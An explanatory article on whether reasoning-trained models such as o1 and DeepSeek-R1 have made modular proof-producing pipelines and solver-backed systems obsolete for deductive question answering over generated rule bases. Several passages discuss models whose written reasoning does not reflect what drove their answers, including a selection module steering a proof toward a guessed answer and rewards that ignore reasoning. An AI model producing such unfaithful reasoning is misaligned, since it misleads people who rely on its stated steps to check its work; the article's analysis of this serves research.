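# Whether reasoning-trained language models have made modular proof-producing reasoners obsolete

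## Rule bases, proof pipelines and reasoning-trained models

Deductive question answering is the task of deciding whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Programs have attempted it since the 1950s, but for most of that time they needed the facts and rules in a formal language, and writing knowledge in that form was a large part of the difficulty. Language models accept facts and rules in English. Since about 2020, researchers have measured how well these models deduce by asking them questions about small, artificial sets of sentences.

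Two families of system now answer these questions. Modular reasoners, or pipelines, split the deduction among components with fixed roles and output a proof. Most date from 2022 or later. In a learned-step pipeline, language models choose the premises and draw each inference. In a solver-backed pipeline, a language model only translates the problem into logic, and a conventional program, the solver, does the deduction. The second family arrived in late 2024. A reasoning-trained model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, is a single language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. It does the whole job in one run, which raises the question of whether pipelines are still useful. The answer may differ between the two kinds of pipeline, and most direct comparisons involve only the solver-backed kind.

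### A rule base and a proof

A rule base is a set of facts and if-then rules, usually the output of a program, from which a system has to answer questions. A very small one could look like this:

1. Anne is young.
2. Anne is kind.
3. Bob is curious.
4. The young are curious.
5. Whoever is curious and kind is a teacher.
6. Teachers are patient.
7. The tall are strong.

The query is whether Anne is patient. No single statement settles it, but three inference steps do. The tree has the conclusion at the top and under each conclusion the premises it rests on:

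```
(10) Anne is patient
 ├─ (6) Teachers are patient
 └─ (9) Anne is a teacher
     ├─ (5) Whoever is curious and kind is a teacher
     ├─ (2) Anne is kind
     └─ (8) Anne is curious
         ├─ (4) The young are curious
         └─ (1) Anne is young
```

The depth of a question is the number of inference steps in the shortest proof of its answer, so this one has depth 3. A question answered by a listed fact, such as whether Anne is young, has depth 0. Statements 3 and 7 are distractors that the proof does not use. Statement 7 never applies, because nobody in the rule base is tall. Statement 3 is more likely to mislead, because it gives the wrong person a property that the proof needs, and a careless reasoner could use it to satisfy rule 5.

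The answer to the query is true, and the answer to "Anne is not patient" is false. "Bob is patient" can be neither proved nor disproved. Bob is curious, but no fact or rule shows that he is kind, so rule 5 does not apply to him. The statement is labeled unknown under the open-world assumption and false under the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement without a proof as false.

### How programs generate rule bases

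Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, used a program to generate hundreds of thousands of such puzzles. The program randomly draws between 1 and 16 facts and between 1 and 9 rules in logical notation. Some of the rule bases give attributes to people, as Anne's does, and others describe animals that like, chase or eat each other. The program then applies the rules until nothing new follows, and records the proofs of every conclusion. Next, at each depth, it uses one proved conclusion as a true question and the negation of another as a false one, and adds an equal number of questions based on statements it could not prove. It then turns everything into English with templates such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind". Because the program does the deduction before it writes the English, every question comes with the right answer.

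In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) rebuilt these rule bases, fixed some faults in the handling of negation, added every possible proof, and created a version with the label "unknown". ProofWriter is also the name of the resulting dataset and of a model they trained on it. The data come in five sets of about 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. In the deepest set, a rule base has between 5 and 21 derivable conclusions, nine or ten on average, and some questions have more than 3,000 different proofs, while Anne's has exactly one. Depth is again the height of the proof tree. This equals the number of steps in a single chain like Anne's, but a proof with several branches can have more steps than levels.

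*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced the other standard dataset, PrOntoQA. Its program starts with a chain of three to ten categories, each a subtype of the next, some with properties attached. It assigns a named individual to one category, makes a chosen number of deductions along the chain, and translates the chain and the deductions into simple English. The query is either the conclusion or its negation, with equal probability, so the only labels are true and false. Every step has the same form: all As are Bs, this is an A, so this is a B. A rule with two conditions, such as rule 5 in Anne's rule base, therefore cannot occur. One version uses invented category names (Alex is a zumpus, zumpuses are tumpuses) so that a model cannot answer from general knowledge.

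PrOntoQA needs distractors to prevent models from finding the right label without deduction. If the query is whether Sally is a vertebrate, and exactly one sentence in the text mentions vertebrates, a model can get the label right by checking whether that sentence contains a "not". Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022, predicted the label almost perfectly when there were no distractors. They therefore insert a sentence about an unconnected category with the opposite property, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate". Their finding shows that answer accuracy, the share of questions that a system answers correctly whatever its reasoning, can be high for reasons that have little to do with deduction.

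### Learned-step pipelines

Deducing one step at a time predates the pipelines of 2022. Tafjord and colleagues trained two versions of their model. One wrote the answer and the whole proof in a single output. The other wrote a single-step conclusion, added it to the rule base, and repeated this until nothing more followed. They trained both on examples up to depth 3 and tested them on questions of depth 5, under the closed-world assumption. The single-output version got 72.9% of the answers right but only 27.4% of the proofs. The step-by-step version got 98.9% of the answers and 87.8% of the proofs right, but it was wasteful because it derived everything it could before looking for the query among the results.

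Large general-purpose models had a related problem with long deductions. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tested DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models were fairly good at single inferences but poor at chaining them, and irrelevant facts in the text made them worse. On the 38 multiple-choice tasks, even the largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance. Saparov and He examined the individual steps InstructGPT wrote. On five-step questions with invented categories, 93.2% of the steps followed strictly from what came before. The model mostly failed when several valid steps were available and it took one that led away from the goal.

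Selection-Inference separates the two skills. One module chooses the premises and another draws the conclusion. In the original both are the same 7-billion-parameter Gopher model, with different worked examples in its input and no additional training. The selection module receives the whole rule base and the query. Creswell and colleagues found that it often made up facts when it could write freely, so they have the model score every existing statement instead and take the most probable one, then repeat this for the next premise. The inference module receives the chosen statements and nothing else, not even the query, and writes one sentence. That sentence joins the rule base and a new round begins. On Anne's rule base a successful run takes three rounds:

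| Round | Premises chosen | Conclusion added to the rule base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 8. Anne is curious |
| 2 | 8, 2, 5 | 9. Anne is a teacher |
| 3 | 9, 6 | 10. Anne is patient |

This first version ran for a preset number of rounds and took the last conclusion as its answer, whether or not it settled the query. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) added the halter, a further language model that checks after each round whether the latest conclusion settles the query. In Anne's case it should pass over "Anne is curious" and "Anne is a teacher" and stop at "Anne is patient". If no conclusion settles the query within the permitted number of rounds, as should happen with Bob's patience, the system returns unknown. They also trained the modules on correct proofs, made the selection module cite premises by label ("sent 3") so that it could only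 use premises it had been given, and used a fourth model to score partial proofs so that the system could pursue several at once and keep the best.

Creswell and Shanahan define a reasoning step as a set of selected statements and one inferred statement. A sequence of steps is connected if every selected statement is either in the original rule base or the conclusion of an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and each conclusion also follows logically from its selected statements. Choosing premises by label guarantees connection, but validity still depends on the inference module, and Creswell and Shanahan say they cannot guarantee every inference. Suppose the selection module picks the statements that Bob is curious, that Anne is kind, and that whoever is curious and kind is a teacher. Nothing new follows from these. If the inference module nevertheless writes "Anne is a teacher",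 the system can still reach the right answer through a proof that is connected but contains an invalid step. Advocates of these systems argue that limiting what each module sees makes the written reasoning more faithful, but faithfulness doesn't guarantee that each step is correct.

### Solver-backed pipelines

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, took the language model out of the deduction altogether. It only does the formalization, the translation of the problem from ordinary language into logic, with a description of the notation and a few examples to guide it. A simplified translation of Anne's rule base would be:

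```
Young(Anne)
Kind(Anne)
Curious(Bob)
Young(x) → Curious(x)
Curious(x) ∧ Kind(x) → Teacher(x)
Teacher(x) → Patient(x)
Tall(x) → Strong(x)
Query: Patient(Anne)
```

For problems of this type, Logic-LM passes the translation to Pyke, a program that can apply rules forwards from the facts or backwards from the query. Working backwards, Pyke starts with the rule that Anne is patient if she is a teacher, then the rule that she is a teacher if she is curious and kind. The facts state that she is kind and young, and a rule derives curious from young. The search does not need the rule about tall people. The solver matches names exactly, so it cannot use Bob being curious to prove that Anne is. A final component puts the answer into words.

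A learned-step pipeline can go wrong in any round, but with a solver the deduction is safe and nearly all of the risk is in the translation. If the notation is malformed, the solver returns an error message, which Logic-LM can send back to the language model for another attempt. Logic-LM falls back on ordinary prompting when the translation will not run. If the notation is well formed but means the wrong thing, there is no error message. With GPT-4 as the translator, 99.0% of the ProofWriter translations ran, but the solver's answer was right for only 79.6% of those. The error can be as small as a misspelling. A sample translation in the appendix to Pan and colleagues' paper declares a predicate "Quiet" and then records the fact that Anne is quiet as "Quite". The solver treats these as two unrelated properties, so a rule about quiet people would not apply to Anne.

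### How reasoning-trained models are made

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Before late 2024, users usually prompted for one with a few worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step". Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialized extension of that trick. The difference is that o1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought", according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024).

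The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own procedure in far more detail. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model and gave their first version, R1-Zero, no examples of reasoning at all. For each training question the model writes 16 responses. Fixed rules then assign each response a reward, partly for a correct final answer and partly for the format: first the reasoning, then the answer, each between its own markers. Training makes the responses that did better than the group average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push depends on a quantity called the advantage,

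A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where r_i is the reward of response i, G is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Leave the format aside and suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. Each right response then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The reward formula does not score the reasoning. A response that correctly derives Anne's patience in three steps earns the full reward, and so does one that mistakes Bob's curiosity for Anne's, because both end in "true". The team deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model. During training, the responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and began to include checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches that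 nobody had shown the model.

The training problems, which follow from the same choice, include 26,000 in mathematics and 15,000 in logic. The logic problems include puzzles that require drawing conclusions from fixed premises, and all have answers that a program can score. The team excluded mathematical proofs because proofs are difficult to verify. R1 therefore learned to deduce without being rewarded for valid proofs.

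R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team first trained the model on a few thousand examples of reasoning that human annotators and another language model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. They also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Later stages added about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning, and more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The first-person voice that hesitates and reconsiders in R1's chain of thought is therefore partly a product decision. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that users may trust this style more than they should.

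R1 outputs its chain of thought before its answer. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article on the preliminary versions of o1, notes that users could not see the model's reasoning steps. A hidden chain of thought may still help a model reach the right answer, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Three things called a proof

People use the word "proof" for the output of all these systems, and the outputs are very different objects.

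A reasoning-trained model writes free text. On Anne's query, it might write that Anne is young and so curious, raise and dismiss the possibility that Bob is relevant, and continue through "teacher" to "patient". This is easy for a person to follow but harder for a program, which must first identify which sentences are steps, which are asides, and which premises each step relies on.

A learned-step pipeline outputs a tree of steps that cite numbered premises, like the tree for Anne above. ProofWriter's model can write an entire tree as one line of symbols, with a label for every fact, rule and intermediate conclusion. A simple program can then confirm that each premise exists, but a person or another program still has to read the English sentences to check that "Anne is a teacher" follows from statements 8, 2 and 5. This is feasible for generated rule bases because their sentences come from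 a small grammar. Saparov and He wrote a program that turns each sentence of a model's chain of thought back into logic and tests whether it follows from the rule base and the earlier steps. It also works on free text, as long as the model keeps to the grammar of the examples in its prompt.

A formal derivation leaves nothing to the reader's understanding of English. A proof checker, a conventional program that accepts a proof only if each step obeys fixed rules, can verify it without a language model. Lean is a widely used language for such proofs. If s1 to s7 are the formalized versions of the seven statements, the complete derivation in Lean is one expression:

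`s6 Anne (s5 Anne (s4 Anne s1) s2)`

The expression reads from the inside out. Rule 4 and fact 1 prove that Anne is curious, rule 5 combines that with fact 2 to prove that she is a teacher, and rule 6 then proves that she is patient. If s3 replaces s1, Lean rejects the expression, because rule 4 requires a proof that Anne is young and s3 proves only that Bob is curious. A solver-backed pipeline is equally exact, although Logic-LM uses its solver mainly to get an answer and passes on only the result.

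### Valid, complete and faithful reasoning

A proof is valid if every step follows from the premises it cites, but researchers differ in how strictly they score validity. In their comparison with an earlier system, Tafjord and colleagues gave credit only when a proof exactly matched one of the reference proofs, so a proof with a single wrong premise got no credit. Saparov and He are more lenient. They count a chain of thought as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even when there are invalid steps elsewhere in the text. They also distinguish between valid steps that skip part of the reasoning, such as going straight from Anne's youth and kindness to "teacher", and valid steps that are misleading. Anne's rule base allows no misleading steps, but an extra rule that the curious are restless would create one, since "Anne is restless" would follow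 without helping to prove the conclusion.

Reasoning is complete if the response mentions every fact and rule the proof needs. The proof about Anne needs statements 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Completeness is easier to test than validity, because one only has to look for the statements in the text, but a complete response can still be invalid. It could mention all five statements and still argue that Anne must be a teacher because teachers are patient and she is patient.

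Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the model's answer. A model might answer "true" because the only rule about patience contains no "not", a shortcut that PrOntoQA's distractors block, and still write out the three correct steps. Its proof would be valid and complete but unfaithful. If a model instead reaches its answer by mistaking Bob's curiosity for Anne's, and writes exactly that, its reasoning is faithful even though it contains an error. An investigator cannot tell whether a proof is faithful from reading it alone, without some evidence about how the model arrived at its answer.

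The literature uses "faithful" inconsistently. Tafjord and colleagues use it in a causal sense. They call their step-by-step proofs faithful because the model actually took those steps, whereas a proof written in one go may be a rationalization after the fact. Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its underlying computation mirrors the definition of logical validity. Pan and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful when the conclusion does not follow from the chain before it, which is closer to what others would call invalid. A claim that a pipeline reasons faithfully may therefore concern only its logic.

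## The case that reasoning-trained models have replaced the pipelines

Few researchers have said outright that proof-producing pipelines are obsolete. The boldest statements come from people at OpenAI and are about software built around language models in general, such as agents that write code or play games. Researchers who study deduction make a smaller claim. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) compared solver-backed pipelines with single models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the standard tests, the solver typically added less than one percentage point for the strongest models. They call this "diminishing performance margins" but still recommend solvers for longer proofs and for uses where someone has to verify the reasoning. They did not test learned-step pipelines.

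*Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) compares formal languages into which GPT-4o-mini, a small model, can translate a problem. It grants that stronger models could make the differences between these languages on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA insignificant. This concession is about how easy the two tests have become, and it leaves open whether a solver is still useful.

The full case for obsolescence therefore has to be put together from several sources, most of them about other tasks.

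### Weaknesses that training has reduced

Pipelines were a reasonable response to the models of 2022. Creswell and colleagues found that performance on logic tasks improved more slowly with model size than performance on other language tasks, so waiting for larger models looked unpromising. On ten reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model inside the Selection-Inference pipeline scored almost three times as high as the same model used directly, and higher than a 280-billion-parameter model without the pipeline. *LAMBADA* (2022), a pipeline that uses a language model to work backwards from the query, much as Pyke does, also beat its competitors on both answers and proofs.

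If the pipelines' structure made up for particular failings in language models, it should lose value as those failings disappear. The main ones were skipping steps, tending to follow the first valid step found, and being unable to back out of dead ends. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports improvements in much the same areas, saying that reinforcement learning helps o1 correct errors, break a task into manageable parts and try another path when one fails. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that during such training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

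If we add the rule that curious people are restless, a 2022 model might derive "Anne is restless" and continue from there. A reasoning-trained model might derive it too, but it can then write that nothing useful follows from it and return to the fact that Anne is curious.

Both descriptions of the training come from the developers, and an AIME answer is a single number, so neither shows how much better the models became at deduction from a rule base. The argument is also stronger against learned-step pipelines than against solver-based ones. A model that selects and infers well by itself has little need of learned steps, but training does not make its deductions exact, as a solver's are.

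### Hand-built structure and general methods

A broader argument comes from the history of AI. *RL for LLMs*, Brown's slides for a Stanford lecture, ends with a passage from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton concludes from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". On this view, researchers who build their own understanding of a problem into a system gain an early advantage but later lose it to simpler methods that use more computation.

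Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on game-playing programs before language models, said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, letting the program think before it acted helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Language models long had no equally good way to use extra computation. One method was to sample many answers and take the most common. According to Brown's slides, this raised the Minerva model's score on a mathematics test from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. Reasoning-trained models can use the extra computation to write a longer chain of thought.

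The software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, controls what the model sees, when it runs and what happens to its output. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that much of what people were building would "eventually be washed away by scale", and that "the ideal harness is no harness". He said this had already happened once. Before reasoning models, engineers built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o or similar models many times to get reasoning behavior. With reasoning models, they could just ask the question directly. The added complexity, he said, "in many ways" made the results worse.

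A learned-step pipeline fits that description closely, since it gets reasoning by calling an ordinary language model many times in a fixed order. Brown, however, was talking about agents and about routers, programs that decide which model should handle a request. He also said that a scaffold can be worth having in the short term, and advised developers not to spend six months on something they might have to throw away. Thibault Sottiaux, also at OpenAI, works on its coding agent Codex. The podcast episode *Scaffolding is coping not scaling, and other lessons from Codex* (2026) presents his team as "ruthlessly removing the harness", though the title's wording may be the podcast's own. The episode is also about agents, specifically coding agents.

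The best-documented case is the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest with six problems and at most 50 submissions for each. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training on code and a hand-designed selection procedure. The model wrote thousands of programs for each part of a problem and generated test inputs for them. The procedure then grouped programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups partly by a learned scoring function, and submitted the best. OpenAI later ran the newer o3 on the same problems with a much simpler procedure.

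| | o1-ioi | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 10,000 per part of a problem | 1,024 per problem |
| Choice of 50 submissions | Grouping, generated tests, learned scoring | The 50 that used the most computation |
| Points out of 600 | 213 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The hand-designed procedure helped o1-ioi, which would have averaged only 156 points with 50 submissions chosen at random. But o3 had learned to do some of this work unprompted. It often wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right and compared its outputs with those of its fast program. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* concludes that such learned techniques "eliminated the need for the hand-engineered clustering and selection pipelines".

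This is good evidence that a better model with little scaffolding can beat a weaker one with a lot. But the comparison changes both the model and the procedure, so it does not show that the old procedure would add nothing to o3.

Brown's later remarks are more careful. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he said that current models can think productively for weeks "if you scaffold them reasonably well". His example was the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an internal OpenAI model had disproved. Other people then got the public GPT-5.5 to produce the disproof by having it list possible strategies and pursue a promising one. Brown estimated that a general-purpose scaffold could automate this for between $1,000 and $100,000. Such a scaffold contains almost no knowledge of geometry, so it fits Sutton's lesson better than a system designed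 for one task.

He also proposed a fairer test. Running a model five times and keeping the best response will nearly always raise its score, so he suggested comparing the result with what the same model achieves when it spends the same total computation thinking for longer. He doubted that combining models would do better in that comparison. Learned-step pipelines have always seemed to need a lot of computation. Selection-Inference has the model score every statement in the rule base for each premise it picks, and a single model could spend that computation on a longer chain of thought. A solver-backed pipeline may do much better, because it needs only one translation, and conventional programs can search a small rule base with very little computation.

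Sutton's lesson is hard to use against solvers. The passage in Brown's slides names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a logic solver is a search program. The part of a solver-backed pipeline that looks hand-built is the fixed arrangement in which the model translates the problem once and then hands it to the solver, and a critic could reject that arrangement while keeping the solver.

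### Errors passed between modules

In a fixed pipeline, each module works with whatever the previous one produced. Suppose that every round needs one correct selection and one correct inference, that each succeeds 95% of the time, and that nothing repairs a mistake. The chance of an entirely correct proof after n rounds is then

0.95^(2n),

which is 74% for three rounds and 36% for ten. If the system caught and repaired half of its errors, each operation would in effect succeed 97.5% of the time, and the figure for ten rounds would be 60%. The numbers are invented, and real errors are not independent, but they show why the ability to go back matters more as proofs get longer.

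The original Selection-Inference had little of that ability, because it never removes a conclusion from the rule base. If the inference module wrongly writes "Bob is kind", the system treats that sentence like a given fact. Later rounds can combine it with the fact that Bob is curious to conclude that he is a teacher, and then that he is patient, and each of those later steps is valid. The restricted view that Creswell and colleagues gave the inference module, so that each conclusion would depend on its stated premises, also prevents it from detecting the error.

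A single model can refer back to its whole chain of thought and withdraw the conclusion that Bob is kind when it rereads the facts. Pipeline designers also considered this problem. Creswell and colleagues show an example in which Selection-Inference recovers from an error, and the later version by Creswell and Shanahan keeps several partial proofs and can drop a bad one. The argument therefore applies most clearly to the simplest pipelines.

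The main risk in using a solver is a bad translation. Wang and colleagues allowed one attempt per problem and substituted a random guess among the possible answers when a translation had invalid syntax. Small models, including small versions of R1, often produced invalid syntax. Larger models mostly wrote valid syntax, and their remaining errors were translations with the wrong meaning. A solver cannot detect these errors, but a model that reasons in English can reread the original sentence.

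The freedom to revise also means a model can abandon a correct conclusion, and Guo and colleagues report that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. Whether revision prevents more errors than separation is an empirical question, and Wang and colleagues found solver-backed pipelines more robust than single models on longer proofs.

### Wording, background knowledge and deduction together

Generated rule bases contain everything a proof needs. Creswell and colleagues explicitly assume that the context contains all the necessary information and that the question has a definite answer. Ordinary text rarely meets these conditions. Suppose Anne's rule base said "Anne teaches at the village school" in place of the rule about curious and kind people. Any reader would conclude that she is a teacher and therefore patient. A selection module that may choose only from the given statements would have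 no rule that people who teach at schools are teachers. A solver would return unknown unless the translator had added that rule. A single model can supply the missing rule as it reads.

The most practical reason for preferring a single model is probably convenience. Wang and colleagues describe the single-model approach as dominant in industry and solver-backed pipelines as common in recent academic work. They consider the single-model approach broadly applicable and easy to deploy, while the pipelines need an external program and a strict translation into logic.

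Learned-step pipelines can handle some variation in wording because their modules are also language models. *LAMBADA* kept its advantage on a dataset with more natural phrasing. These pipelines have more difficulty using background knowledge, but not every task calls for it. If the task is to decide what follows from the given statements alone, adding a premise is a mistake, even when the premise is true.

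The last part of the argument is that a single model can write out a proof on request, as a tree or in a formal language, so no separate proof-producing system is needed. R1 was a weak candidate for this because, according to Guo and colleagues, its structured output was worse than that of existing models. They expected to fix this in the next version, since suitable training would not be hard to set up.

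### Accuracy and checkable reasoning

Even if this case is right about accuracy, the pipelines could still have a purpose. Creswell and colleagues claimed two benefits for their system, better answers and a record of how it reached them. Its inference module never sees the question, so it cannot choose a conclusion to suit a desired answer. They contrast this with an ordinary chain of thought, which comes before the answer but does not have to determine it. A reward that ignores the reasoning, like R1's, does not require the answer to follow from it.

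The only purpose of o1-ioi's selection procedure was to raise its score in a programming contest, where judges test a submitted program the same way however it was chosen. When o3 scored higher without the procedure, dropping it lost nothing. Replacing a proof pipeline with a single model also gives up the proof, unless the model supplies one that somebody can check, and the contest result does not reflect that loss.

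A supporter of the single model can reply that the model should write a formal proof and pass it to a proof checker. That would make the proof-search modules unnecessary, but the checker would remain as a separate program with a fixed role.

### Models that call a solver themselves

Code execution also complicates the contest result. OpenAI trained o1 to write and run code, and o3 used the same ability to test its solutions. When o3 compares a fast program with a slow one that tries every possibility, a conventional computer does the exhaustive search. A model that wrote Anne's rule base as a logic program and ran it would be doing roughly what Logic-LM does, except that the model would have chosen this approach itself.

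Such a system is a hybrid, so its success is not evidence that solvers are unnecessary. *Intermediate Languages Matter* describes it as the ideal form of a solver-backed system, in which the model detects when a solver would help and calls it without involving the user. It also warns that building one could be a major challenge, which researchers have since approached by training models to call solvers. Even Brown, in the Latent Space interview, did not object to giving a game-playing model a tool that checks whether a move is legal, but he wanted the model to decide when to use it.

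R1 is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because the version Guo and colleagues describe could not use tools. The single models in Wang and colleagues' comparison also had to answer without a solver. These results support the claim that a language model can match a solver-backed pipeline on short proofs, while o3's contest score mainly supports letting the model decide how to use its tools.

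## The case that checkable proofs are still needed

People who want to keep explicit proofs tend to make two arguments at once. The first is that a modular pipeline shows how a system reached its answer, because each module receives only part of the problem and so the written steps must have produced the answer. The second is that a small independent program can check a proof to establish that the answer follows from the premises, however the system reached it. This second argument doesn't require a modular pipeline, since any system may write the proof, including a reasoning-trained model. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both call for a proof that people can inspect, but a person can consistently accept one and reject the other.

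### Restricting what each module receives

Creswell and Shanahan give the most exact version of the argument for the pipeline. Let q be the question and C₀ the original rule base. In round k, the selection module picks a set of statements s_k, and the inference module writes a conclusion i_k, which joins the rule base:

```
s_k     = Select(q, C_k)
i_k     = Infer(s_k)
C_(k+1) = C_k ∪ {i_k}
```

The question appears in the first line but not in the second. The halter, which decides when to stop and gives the answer, receives the latest conclusion and the question but not the rule base. For multiple-choice questions, it first judges whether the conclusion is enough to answer the question, then picks an option using only the conclusion and the list of options. The halter can therefore answer only from a written conclusion.

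In this notation, a sequence of steps is connected if every statement in s_k belongs to C_k, and valid if each i_k also follows from s_k. The inference module is not given the question, so it can't tailor its conclusions to it. This restriction is meant to make invalid steps less likely. EntailmentWriter, an earlier system without this restriction, writes a whole proof tree in one output. On ProofWriter questions, its last conclusion often helped to answer the question but did not follow from the statements it cited.

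The training adds a further safeguard because Creswell and Shanahan trained each module separately and never trained the whole pipeline to get answers right.

### What the experiments found

Creswell and Shanahan used a 7-billion-parameter language model for every module. They tested the pipeline on ProofWriter questions of depth 1, 2, 3 and 5, leaving out those whose correct answer is "unknown". They mainly compared it with a model of the same size trained to write the whole proof and then the answer. They also tried an intermediate design in which one model writes the proof and a separate halter gives the answer. Some versions added the search over partial proofs.

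| System | Depth 1 | Depth 5 | All depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes proof and answer | 70.9% | 60.4% | 65.4% |
| One model writes proof, halter answers | 97.0% | 44.6% | 79.9% |
| One model writes proof, halter answers, with search | 98.7% | 56.8% | 85.4% |
| Full pipeline, no search | 98.3% | 38.4% | 78.3% |
| Full pipeline, with search | 99.4% | 63.4% | 88.1% |

The full pipeline outperforms the single model, mostly because a separate halter gives the answer, which raises accuracy from 65.4% to 79.9%. Also splitting selection from inference makes the system slightly less accurate without search and about three points more accurate with it. The depth-5 results favor the single model, because random guessing gets half of these true-or-false questions right, whereas a pipeline that runs out of rounds returns "unknown" and gets no credit.

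The second test used school science questions that come with supporting statements. When the statements included distractors, the full pipeline with search got 72.9% of the questions right and the intermediate design with search got 76.2%. But the intermediate design made up facts in its proofs for 40% of the problems, while the full pipeline made up none, a benefit that answer accuracy doesn't measure.

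Creswell and Shanahan tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning. For ProofWriter, they deleted every fact and left only the rules, so that no valid proof was possible. The single model's accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 61.2%. It had evidently been getting its answers some other way, perhaps by looking for a rule whose conclusion resembled the question. The pipeline, tested without search, fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mainly because it returned "unknown" for 69.7% of the questions. For the science questions, they replaced the supporting statements with ones from a different problem. The single model still got 30.0% right, compared with 9.4% for the pipeline.

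This is good evidence that restricted modules make a system rely more on its premises. However, the comparison is with small models from 2022, none of which was reasoning-trained. Whether the answers of today's models depend on their chains of thought is a separate empirical question.

On ProofWriter, the pipeline returned "unknown" for 69.7% of the questions and was right on 29.5%, so it was wrong on less than 1%. When it did answer, it was almost always right, even though the facts it needed were missing. Blind guessing would have produced about as many wrong answers as right ones. A plausible explanation is that the selection module found a rule that matched the question, and the inference module output the rule's conclusion as if its conditions were met. For example, one rule in the training data ends "then the lion is nice". Asked whether the lion is nice, the pipeline could select this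 rule, conclude that the lion is nice, and answer correctly by an invalid step.

### How a guess can steer the proof

The main objection is that the selection module receives the question, even though the inference module does not, so it can pick statements that suit an answer it has in effect already guessed. The model that scores partial proofs during search also receives the question, and search raised accuracy at depth 5 from 38.4% to 63.4%. The question therefore influences every round of the proof.

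Some of this influence is necessary, because a selection module without the question would have no basis for choosing one valid step over another. The system would have to derive everything, as the step-by-step version of ProofWriter's model did. Pyke also starts from the query when it works backwards. In strict deduction, the influence doesn't harm the answer either. If the premises are consistent and every inference is valid, the conclusion follows from the premises however the steps were chosen. A selection module might favor "Anne is patient" because kind people in its training text were usually patient, and then find the proof through "curious" and "teacher". The answer would still be correct, and the proof would be part of its cause, since without a proof the pipeline should have returned "unknown". But a reader of the proof would learn nothing about the guess that directed the search.

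Steering does more damage when the evidence conflicts, as it often does outside generated rule bases. Suppose a file on a prospective tenant says that she has twice paid late and that her last landlord praised her, and the system has one rule for each. A selection module biased by her name could pass on only the late payments, and the inference module would then infer that she is unreliable. Each step would follow from its premises, and her name would not appear in the proof. Creswell and colleagues include an example with an ambiguous answer, and present the written steps as a justification of the answer their system gave. A different selection might have justified another answer equally well.

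The other part of the objection is that each module is a large neural network. The written steps record what passes between modules, but not how each module got from its input to its output. The inference module could write "Anne is a teacher" because this follows from the three statements it was given, or because the sentence resembles thousands in its training data. Anne's three-step proof takes three selections and three inferences, so the computation goes unrecorded in six places instead of one.

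Smaller gaps have the advantage of being easier to test. Given correct premises, the inference module wrote the expected conclusion in at least 99.9% of ProofWriter cases at every depth. On the science questions, only 64% of its conclusions passed an automatic test of similarity to the reference conclusion. That test may well reject some good conclusions, but the evidence that the module infers correctly is still much stronger for template sentences than for ordinary English.

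A solver-backed pipeline has no such gap in the deduction, because the solver's result depends only on the translation it receives. But the translator is a language model that receives the whole problem. If it guesses that Bob is patient and adds a premise that he is kind, the solver will derive the guess.

So restricted modules prevent an answer from bypassing the written steps entirely, but they don't guarantee that the steps are valid or that they include everything that influenced the answer. Training the modules separately probably helps, because the selection module then gets no reward for steering the others towards a particular answer. Training the whole pipeline by reinforcement learning on its final answers, the obvious way to modernize it, would remove that protection.

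### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

The argument for proof checking avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the claim about causes. The prover, the system that writes the proof, can be a single opaque model whose intermediate work contains guesses, digressions and contradictions, as long as the finished proof passes the check.

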